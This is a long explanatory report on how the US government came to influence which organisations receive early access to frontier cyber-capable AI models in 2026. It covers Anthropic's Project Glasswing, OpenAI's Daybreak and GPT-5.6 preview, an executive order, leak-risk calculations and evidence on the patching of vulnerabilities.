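# Government Involvement in Choosing Who Gets Early Access to Frontier AI Models

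## How early access works and how governments came into it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Developers do not always release such a model to everyone at once. In 2026, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI gave some of their most capable models first to selected companies and institutions, often called trusted partners. This practice is called early access.

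At first, developers chose who got early access. Then the US government began to influence their choices. Officials informally objected to adding partners for one model, the Commerce Department restricted two others with an export-control order, and the administration asked OpenAI to limit a preview. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, provides for the government and developers to select trusted partners together. The order is public, but the White House has not published the procedure for carrying it out. Evidence about particular decisions often comes from unnamed people speaking to reporters, and officials sometimes deny their accounts.

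### Why release a model in stages

The usual reason for giving some users early access is that the same capability helps both attackers and defenders. A model that can find a flaw in a web browser can help the browser's maker repair it or a criminal exploit it. If both get the model on the same day, the criminal has the easier job, since the maker must confirm the flaw, write a patch and wait for users to install it. A staged release is meant to give the maker a head start. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic started with a limited group so that defenders could begin securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

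Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 together with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that the company did not plan to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

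The model was also far better than earlier models at turning flaws into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had done this with flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic engineers with no security training could leave the model running overnight and have a complete attack by morning.

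Anthropic made these measurements itself. When it published them, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so outsiders could inspect only a small part of the evidence. Anthropic did pay outside contractors to check 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases they gave the flaw exactly the same severity as the model had.

### Who received Mythos Preview

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits so that cost would not limit the early work.

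The terms allowed only defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic expected partners to search their own code for vulnerabilities, test compiled programs without looking at the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a system with its owner's permission. The additional organisations could also scan open-source software, which many other companies depend on.

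Anthropic chose the recipients. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, Anthropic says that limiting the release was its own decision, made because of what it saw in internal testing. It says its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require the restriction. Government organisations were among the outside testers, and Anthropic was discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials. Neither the announcement nor the system card describes those officials as helping to choose partners.

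The government's role in the first expansion is less clear. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 that already had access. The new group included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic looked for organisations where a breach of their code could cause a catastrophe, and for most of them it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. The company wrote that the expansion followed several weeks of "close collaboration" with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, which could mean anything from general advice to a review of every name.

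How long a head start lasts depends on how quickly other developers catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A month earlier, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) had described OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 as being as capable as Mythos Preview. OpenAI had released GPT‑5.5 widely, though with safeguards that block many requests useful for an attack. A developer that holds back its own model therefore controls only part of what attackers can get.

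Anthropic later combined a general and a limited release, offering one new model in two forms in June. According to their joint system card, Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had additional safeguards that block work in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was only for a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing. The partner list therefore determines who gets fewer restrictions, while the public still gets the underlying model.

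### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI had taken a similar route with GPT‑5.5. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 May, set out three levels of access. Ordinary users had GPT‑5.5 with its standard safeguards. Defenders who passed OpenAI's vetting met fewer refusals on tasks such as analysing malware or checking a patch. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, could use GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for more sensitive work such as penetration testing. OpenAI did not expect GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to be much more capable than GPT‑5.5, and the main difference was that it would refuse fewer requests.

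Four days later OpenAI launched Daybreak, which combined these models with tools for finding and fixing flaws, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. In June it added a partner programme. Until then approved organisations had mostly used the models for their own security, but Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that participating security vendors could now use GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access in products and services for their customers. One approved vendor can therefore use the model to serve many organisations that OpenAI has not vetted itself. By August the partners included Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

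Under the rules in force in late November 2026, OpenAI reviews each application to Daybreak and considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and what the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more widely. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, while Daybreak Red, which has specialised cyber models, is for approved businesses. Governments have a separate application form. OpenAI designed the scheme after talking to federal and state officials, among others, but under these rules OpenAI itself decides on each applicant.

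### Tester, user and selector

A government can have three roles in early access, and "vetting" can refer to any of them. As a tester, it examines a model for dangerous capabilities. As a user, it works with the model, for example to protect its own networks, as a ministry would if it applied for Daybreak. As a selector, it influences which other organisations get access.

Government involvement began with testing. In July 2023 seven developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made a voluntary commitment to the Biden administration to have their systems security-tested before release, partly by independent experts. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the government body that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

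Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Their agreements, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, allow CAISI to evaluate models before public release and continue testing afterwards. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, because evaluators learn little about what a model can do when it refuses a request. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some work can take place in classified settings. By 5 May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

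The 2023 commitments and the later agreements, as the parties have publicly described them, cover testing, research and information sharing. None of these arrangements let the government choose who gets early access. A developer could give CAISI a model, read the agency's findings and then offer the model to any company it liked. Still, an agency that has tested a model knows what it can do before almost anyone else, so its officials are well placed to argue about who should have it. On the day NIST announced the new agreements, Axios reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

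Four US bodies come up repeatedly:

- CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements and is the industry's main contact point in government for this work.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence agency. Under Executive Order 14409 its director determines which models have cyber capabilities above a classified threshold, and these are the "covered frontier models" to which the order's procedure applies.
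- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president on cybersecurity policy and coordinates it across agencies.
- The Commerce Department is the parent of NIST and so of CAISI. It also administers export controls on commercial technology, which gives it legal powers over access that CAISI lacks.

### Notification, consultation and veto

A government that acts as selector may have very little power over a partner list or a great deal. Three terms mark the degrees:

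- Notification: the developer tells the government which organisations will get access. It does not need an answer.
- Consultation: the developer asks for the government's view of the proposed names, considers it, and makes the decision itself.
- Veto: the government can block a name, and the developer cannot then give that organisation access.

A government has a consultation right if the developer can go ahead after an official objects, however forcefully, and a veto if it cannot. It is hard to tell from outside which applies, since a developer that drops a name from its list may have been persuaded by the objection or may have feared the consequences of refusing. Even a request with no legal force can work as a veto if developers are afraid to refuse it.

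The scale also covers only the power to keep organisations out. A government may propose organisations to include, and a developer may find a proposal as hard to reject as an objection.

Anthropic's documents do not show that it even told officials who would get access to the model when Project Glasswing launched, since the discussions they mention were about the model and its capabilities. The "close collaboration" before the June expansion could mean that Anthropic consulted officials about whom to include, but it could equally mean that officials gave general advice on which industries to cover and never saw a list.

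### Main events, April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.
- 5 May: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 7 to 11 May: OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber and launches Daybreak.
- 2 June: Anthropic extends Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations.
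- Early June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, whose 30-day review window is voluntary and gives the government no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).
- Mid-June: a government directive bars foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and company executives plan a meeting at the Commerce Department, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Set to Meet Trump Officials Over AI Security Concerns* (2026).
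- 26 June: OpenAI limits GPT‑5.6 Sol at the administration's request, and Anthropic says that the administration has approved a limited release of its strongest cyber model, according to the Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026).
- 30 June: the Commerce Department lifts its restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a reversal discussed in Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).
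- Mid-July: the White House launches Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and companies deal with software vulnerabilities.
- 17 July: CNBC, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two unnamed people for the claim that the administration now decides who gets new models. A White House official denies that it approves companies' releases.
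- Early August: an official tells CBS News that the voluntary framework for carrying out the executive order is final, in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
- 4 August: developers review the framework in Washington, and Fortune (2026), which still calls the text a draft, reports that the White House has no plans to publish it.
- 10 August: OpenAI expands its partner programme in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).
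- September: the framework remains unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, while companies seek trusted-partner status without knowing how membership works, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.
- 29 September: six technology companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises.
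- 4 October: President Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy.
- 6 October: Anthropic says that Glasswing members will move to the Specialized Access tier of its expanded Cyber Verification Program, to which security teams can apply.
- 3 December: officials and the accord's signatories agree dates for the first controls and audits, the earliest of them 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

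## What a choice of partners has to weigh

A company or government choosing partners for a model like Mythos Preview has to weigh how many systems each candidate could repair, how well it can keep the model secure, how much computing capacity it would use, and what advantage it would gain over competitors. These considerations often conflict. A large software maker can repair flaws for a billion users, but it has thousands of employees who might misuse their access or lose control of it. A hospital group may need protection more urgently but lack the staff to use the model.

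### Differential access

Before Project Glasswing began, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, introduced the term "differential access" for shaping who can use AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The report criticises developers for restricting capabilities that criminals could misuse without first checking whether important defenders could use them safely. Attackers may get similar capabilities anyway, by stealing a model, building one, or using an open-source model slightly behind the frontier. If developers have shut out defenders in the meantime, organisations become increasingly exposed, which the report calls an "offensive overhang".

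How far to restrict a model depends on the risk. Developers can promote low-risk capabilities widely, or even publish them. They would vet and monitor users of riskier ones, and give the most dangerous only to a few defenders.

To choose those defenders, a developer first sets a specific goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source libraries. It drops candidates that do not meet basic standards for security, legal compliance and monitoring. It rates the rest on criticality (how much others depend on them) and maturity (how securely and readily they can adopt the tools). Organisations that score high on both are "keystone defenders". The report's examples include Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco. Eleven months later, all six were Glasswing launch partners, with the Linux Foundation representing Linux.

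Power and water companies are harder to rank because many people depend on them, but they often have old equipment and few specialists. The report gives them high priority too, with extra support. For the most powerful models, it suggests that the model's operator keep the model in-house, use it to simulate attacks on the defenders' systems, and give them the results. This prevents access from leaking through the defenders, but they must open sensitive systems to the operator.

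*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the case for a head start as a mathematical game. A developer decides when a defender and an attacker each get a new model, and the two then race to patch or exploit a set of software flaws. The defender has more steps to complete because it must get a patch tested and installed, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the flaw was. Each side attempts one step per round, and its chance of success depends on which model it has.

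An attack does damage *d* × (1 − *c*), where *d* is the damage if nobody has installed the patch and *c* is the share of users who have. If another 10% of all users install the patch in each round, an attack three rounds after the patch is released does 70% of the full damage.

In this game, giving both sides the better model at the same time does not help the defender and can leave it worse off, because the defender still has more steps to complete. Keeping the model from both sides leaves the same imbalance. The defender gains when it has the new model while the attacker still has the old one. The developer chooses how long that period lasts by weighing the defender's gain against the drawbacks of delaying general release.

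These results depend on simplifications. In the game, the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, and the attacker cares only about doing damage. Landolt and colleagues took their capability figures from a panel of language models in place of human experts. The game also has only one defender, so it cannot show which of several hundred companies should get a model. The defender's head start lasts only until the attacker gets the new model too.

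Some of the doubts about differential access come from its own proponents. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that security researchers have long valued openness, that attackers might respond by hacking the chosen defenders, and that favouring some companies could raise antitrust problems beyond its authors' expertise. Two researchers behind the idea, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), returned to it after Glasswing began. In *Beyond Glasswing*, they accept that restricted access delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They still support it as a way to gain time, but they think the time is wasted unless someone turns the models into tools that hospitals, ports and utilities can use. Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle is more critical, arguing in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable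 AI models?* that policymakers misread how attackers and defenders operate, and that limits on access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else.

### How leak risk grows with the number of partners

Nobody has published a measured leak rate for early-access partners, so the numbers here are illustrative. If each partner has a 1% chance of leaking access over some period, and one partner's failure does not affect another's, the chance that none of *n* partners leaks is 0.99ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

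| Number of partners | At 1% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 120 | 70% | 11% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

The first Glasswing group had roughly 50 partners, and the June expansion brought it to roughly 200. In this example, 200 partners with a 0.1% chance each of leaking are less likely to produce a leak than 50 with a 1% chance each, so security matters more than the number of partners. That is a reason to impose security requirements on every partner before limiting how many there are.

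In practice, some partners are more secure than others. If 49 partners each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and a fiftieth has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 14%. Without the fiftieth partner, it falls to about 5%. A selector that can identify the weakest candidate can therefore reduce the risk more than one that simply keeps the list short.

Partners' failures can also be linked. Suppose the only weak point is a contractor that serves every partner and has a 1% chance of leaking the model. The chance of a leak is then 1% whether there are 50 partners or 120, so shortening the list doesn't reduce it, and a single failure could expose every partner's access at once. Partners that rely on the same login system or cloud provider have a similar problem.

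The formula also leaves out the benefit of adding a partner, and the harm of excluding an organisation whose flaws nobody else will find. If each partner has a 1% chance of a leak, adding a fifty-first raises the chance of at least one leak by about 0.6 percentage points. If any leak would do the same harm, adding that partner is worthwhile when it prevents attacks that would do more than about 0.6% of that harm. A company that maintains software used in every hospital might easily meet that threshold, while one that duplicates another partner's work might not. Leaks are not all equally harmful, however, because a developer can cut off a stolen login but cannot recall a stolen copy of the model.

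### The unauthorised access in April 2026

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had been using it since. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source was a person familiar with the matter, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. That person said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes.

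Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, describes how the group gained access, according to Bloomberg. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group also guessed the model's online location, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reports that the company had no evidence of the access reaching its core systems or going beyond the vendor's environment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a later bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, says Anthropic reported revoking the access. Anthropic's statements support the central claim that outsiders got in through a vendor, but the details of how they did it come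 from Bloomberg.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people inside the partner companies probably had access. He expected the risk to grow as Anthropic added organisations. He also said that China must already have breached the model, but he inferred this from the forum group's success and offered no other evidence.

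His general point about numbers is sound, but the April case is a poor example of it. According to the reports, the access came through a contractor working for Anthropic, so a shorter list of Glasswing partners would not have prevented it. A selector who counts only the organisations on the list will overlook their vendors and the developer's.

### What the partners found and repaired

After about a month, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many vulnerabilities its partners had fixed in total.

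Anthropic's (2026) dashboard on its search of open-source software, updated on 2 November, shows 5,087 reported vulnerabilities in 680 projects, found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. To Anthropic's knowledge, maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about 12%, and a patch protects only the users who install it. Outside security firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without that check, so some may be false alarms.

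Fixing vulnerabilities is slow because people have to check each report and design a fix. In May, some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies working on their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. This supports choosing partners who control the code they search and have people to repair it. Adding another partner to search the same open-source project may only increase the number of reports waiting for a fix.

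In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier criticized the May results, complaining that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it withheld the details because publishing a flaw before users can install a fix would put them at risk. The industry convention is to wait 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch.

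An independent study published in November, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), used public vulnerability records to compare 13 Glasswing firms, including Anthropic, with Chinese technology firms that could not get the model. The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed relative to the Chinese firms. They also disclosed about two and a half times as many with a high potential impact, so the increase was not limited to trivial bugs. Vendors took no longer to fix reported flaws than before.

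Mosk also looked for signs that attackers had used the extra disclosures. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' disclosed vulnerabilities within a month. After it, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, because the number of disclosed vulnerabilities doubled while the number exploited did not change. This is good evidence that disclosing more flaws did not help attackers, but it does not show that there were fewer attacks.

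The comparison is less certain because Anthropic had chosen firms that were already large and capable, and because Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Mosk tested for a change in Chinese disclosure around the launch and found none. He made a second comparison with large firms outside China, but it had to stop in May because some of them may have joined Glasswing in June. Neither comparison shows whether users installed the patches.

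### How long the head start lasts

Estimates of the lead depend on the rival and the skill being measured. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt report in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that GPT‑5.5 followed Mythos Preview within weeks and scored close to it on cybersecurity benchmarks. The difference was larger on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks whose development Anthropic supported. Mosk cites scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT‑5.5. On a separate academic benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and GPT‑5.5 for 120. These figures only partly counter Schneier's scepticism, because he was writing about finding flaws and both tests measure exploiting them.

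Chinese models were further behind. GLM‑5.2, released by China's Z.ai in mid-June, scored 21.4 on ExploitBench. UK AISI, Britain's government testing institute, found that leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, Chinese developers would have matched it between August and November 2026. Ee and Kraprayoon put the usual lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at about eight months. That lag matters a great deal for criminal use, because developers can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

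On these figures, the partners had a few weeks before a near-equal American rival appeared, and perhaps four to eight months before attackers could expect to have a similar model without any developer's permission. Nearly seven months after the launch, about 4,450 of the open-source vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. Careful vetting lowers the risk of a leak, but a selector who takes three months to vet a hospital supplier may use up much of the time that supplier needed for repairs.

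### Computing capacity and commercial advantage

Running a model on millions of lines of code takes a lot of computing power. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. If a developer has little spare capacity, a new partner can slow the work of existing ones. White House officials raised this concern about their own access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Giving some defenders a cheaper model would free capacity, and that model may be good enough for routine searches. The problem will grow if Anthropic is right that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools.

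Access is also worth money. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes it as a new source of competitive advantage, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Three of the Glasswing launch partners, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Mosk's comparison group of large firms then outside the programme includes nine other cybersecurity vendors.

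The launch also affected independent researchers, many of whom earn bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws in their software. Mosk estimates that researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there after the launch. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code, and they were no less likely to remain active. Some excluded companies therefore got more outside help, which offset a little of their disadvantage.

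Early access gives the chosen partners an advantage over their competitors, which a selector cannot remove without giving up staged release. The selector can make the advantage easier to justify by explaining its criteria, as *Asymmetry by Design* recommends, and by shortening the wait for competitors who meet the same security standard.

### What governments and developers each know

The US government is better placed to judge which targets interest attackers. It has classified intelligence, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that it understands which systems federal agencies and critical infrastructure depend on. A small supplier that looks unimportant to Anthropic may make a part that every power station uses. Officials may also know of a candidate's ties to a hostile state that an ordinary background check would miss. Only the government can organise finding and fixing flaws in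 software it wrote for its own use.

These are reasons to give officials a role in selection. War on the Rocks published a stronger version of the argument, in which the administration would decide who gets full-strength cyber tools and qualified defenders would have verified and logged access.

Developers know more about the model and its use than the government does. They see its capabilities first, and they know how much computing capacity they have and what each extra partner would cost. They can also monitor how partners use the model and notice unusual account activity. An agency such as CAISI can learn about capabilities through testing, but it depends on the developer for most of the rest. The government therefore cannot easily judge whether a developer lacks the capacity for 70 more partners unless the developer shares its figures.

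Neither a developer nor a government can easily judge a partner's internal security. Certificates, past incidents and monitoring all help, but partners have good reasons to limit monitoring, since their work with the model reveals their own weaknesses and their customers' data. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that competing developers may offer looser monitoring to attract users. A government could prevent that by setting a minimum monitoring standard for all developers, without choosing any partners itself.

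The developer and the government also have their own interests. A developer may prefer partners who will become large customers. The government wants the model for its own work, and its intelligence agencies sometimes benefit when a flaw stays unfixed. The NSA used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft's software from at least 2012, and the flaw became public only in 2017. A foreign software maker might reasonably wonder whether the NSA would want it to have a model that finds such flaws.

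Officials could contribute much of what they know without having a veto, by suggesting organisations the developer has overlooked or explaining why a candidate worries them. This is harder when the concern rests on classified intelligence. If officials cannot say why they object to a company, the developer cannot test the objection and can only decide how far to trust them.

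## Informal requests: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

In late April 2026, about three weeks after launching Project Glasswing, Anthropic wanted to give roughly 70 more companies and organisations access to Mythos Preview, which would have raised the total from about 50 to about 120. Members of the Trump administration told the company they disagreed with the plan but issued no order.

Two months later the administration asked more of OpenAI, requesting that it release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of customers that the government had approved. OpenAI agreed but said publicly that it disliked the arrangement, and it released the model to everyone 13 days later.

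### The plan for 70 more Mythos partners

The Wall Street Journal first reported the April objection. An administration official, who asked for anonymity because the conversations were private, then confirmed it in a story that The Edge Singapore published on 30 April. The official said members of the administration had told Anthropic that they disagreed with the plan. The Decoder, however, wrote that the White House had "rejected" the expansion, and The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* described Anthropic as "blocked". Neither article mentions an order or an explicit threat, so the official's milder account is safer to rely on.

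Officials reportedly objected because they feared that more users would mean more chances for misuse. According to The Next Web, the unauthorised access on launch day had also made them more anxious about any expansion, although it came through a contractor rather than a partner.

They also worried about computing capacity. The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports that David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. Until then, officials thought, giving 70 more organisations access might slow the government's own work with the model.

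Anthropic disputed this. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* quotes a spokesperson's statement that "compute is not a constraint". The company was having "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more organisations. The statement contained no capacity figures, and the two positions may be closer than they sound. Anthropic could have had enough computing power for 120 partners at the current rate of use but too little if federal agencies began using the model heavily.

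### The government as a customer

The White House wanted the federal government to use Mythos more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a White House meeting on 17 April while the administration was seeking wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent represented the government. Both sides called the meeting productive.

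The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the Office of Management and Budget had directed agencies not to use the company's products. *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*, an Axios article citing unnamed sources, reported that by the end of April the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and adopt new models, including Mythos. One source called it a way to "save face and bring em back in". Officials invited companies to meetings that included "table reads" of possible guidance. The White House told Axios that any announcement would come from the president and that anything else was speculation.

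The National Security Agency was already using Mythos, and other agencies were asking for it. The Pentagon could still use Anthropic's models while it was fighting the company in court, though a source told Axios that it did so under older terms and did not receive the latest updates.

In the same week, the White House was trying to get federal agencies access to the model and to keep 70 other organisations from getting it. The Next Web saw this as a contradiction. The two efforts are consistent if officials believed that capacity was fixed, because each new company would then leave less for the agencies. But this concern also gave the government a reason to object that was unrelated to whether a candidate was suitable. A hospital supplier with excellent security and serious flaws in its software, which the model could help fix, would use as much capacity as a supplier that should never have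 the model.

It is hard to tell which reason mattered more. If officials were mainly worried about security, they would probably have objected to particular organisations with weak protection, but the reports mention only the number of additions and name no organisations. If they were mainly worried about capacity, their objection should have faded as Anthropic's new data-centre deals began to add it.

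Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that when an agency regulates through a contract, the terms it negotiates become the administration's policy in practice. Other agencies that dislike the result, she said, then look for exceptions. She was talking about the Pentagon dispute, but the government's position as a buyer also complicates the Mythos objection, since officials with an interest in using the model were commenting on who else should have it.

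### What happened to the expansion

On 2 June, 34 days after the official confirmed the objection, Anthropic announced that it was expanding the programme to about 150 more organisations, over twice the number it had planned in April. It said it had collaborated closely with the US government and others before the expansion.

It is unclear how the two plans were related. The 150 may have included all of the original 70 or only some of them. Officials may have dropped their objection once Anthropic had more capacity, or Anthropic may have changed the list to satisfy them. It is also unclear how long the objection delayed access, because Anthropic's planned date for admitting the 70 is not public.

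The available evidence suggests that Anthropic consulted the government rather than just notifying it, since the company said it was discussing additional parties with the government. It is harder to show that the government had a veto. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House, because it had no specific authority to block the expansion and no set threshold for doing so. The White House's leverage was the threat of worsening an already bad relationship with the company.

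That leverage may have been enough to make Anthropic wait. Messages showing that Anthropic was ready to give the 70 organisations access but held off until officials agreed would support calling the objection a temporary veto. If any of the 70 got access while officials still objected, "consultation" would clearly be the right term.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI tried to avoid a late dispute by involving the government early. It previewed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, including in chief executive Sam Altman's White House meetings in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI thought it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer or the launch group to be as small as 20.

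A source told Axios that the request came from the White House science office and the national cyber director's office (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). On 24 June, Altman told employees that OpenAI would first give access to a few partners because the government had asked it to. The Information reported that he wrote in a memo the next day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

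Negotiations continued after OpenAI agreed to a limited launch. After OpenAI had shared its plan with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned him against proceeding without sign-off from more agencies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* attributes this account to The Information. A source gave Axios a gentler version, in which Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

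Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after an export-control order from the Commerce Department. That gave OpenAI more reason to take an informal request from the same administration seriously, although nobody is reported to have threatened OpenAI with a similar order.

The source who spoke to Axios said the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's tests partly support this. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. But when OpenAI tested it on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack without assembling a complete one on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "critical" cyber level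 in its safety rules.

The limit also covered Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models in the series. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which the public could already use. Both Terra and Luna did better on a cyber benchmark when they had more time to reason, which may have justified including them, but OpenAI did not explain their inclusion separately in its announcement.

OpenAI wrote that it chose a phased release partly because benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. Some sort of preview was therefore likely even without the government's request, which affected how small the preview was and who had a say in the customer list.

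### Who was included

About 20 companies had access at launch. OpenAI had not named any of them when it announced the preview, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one way to get access was through Amazon's Bedrock, a platform businesses use to run AI models.

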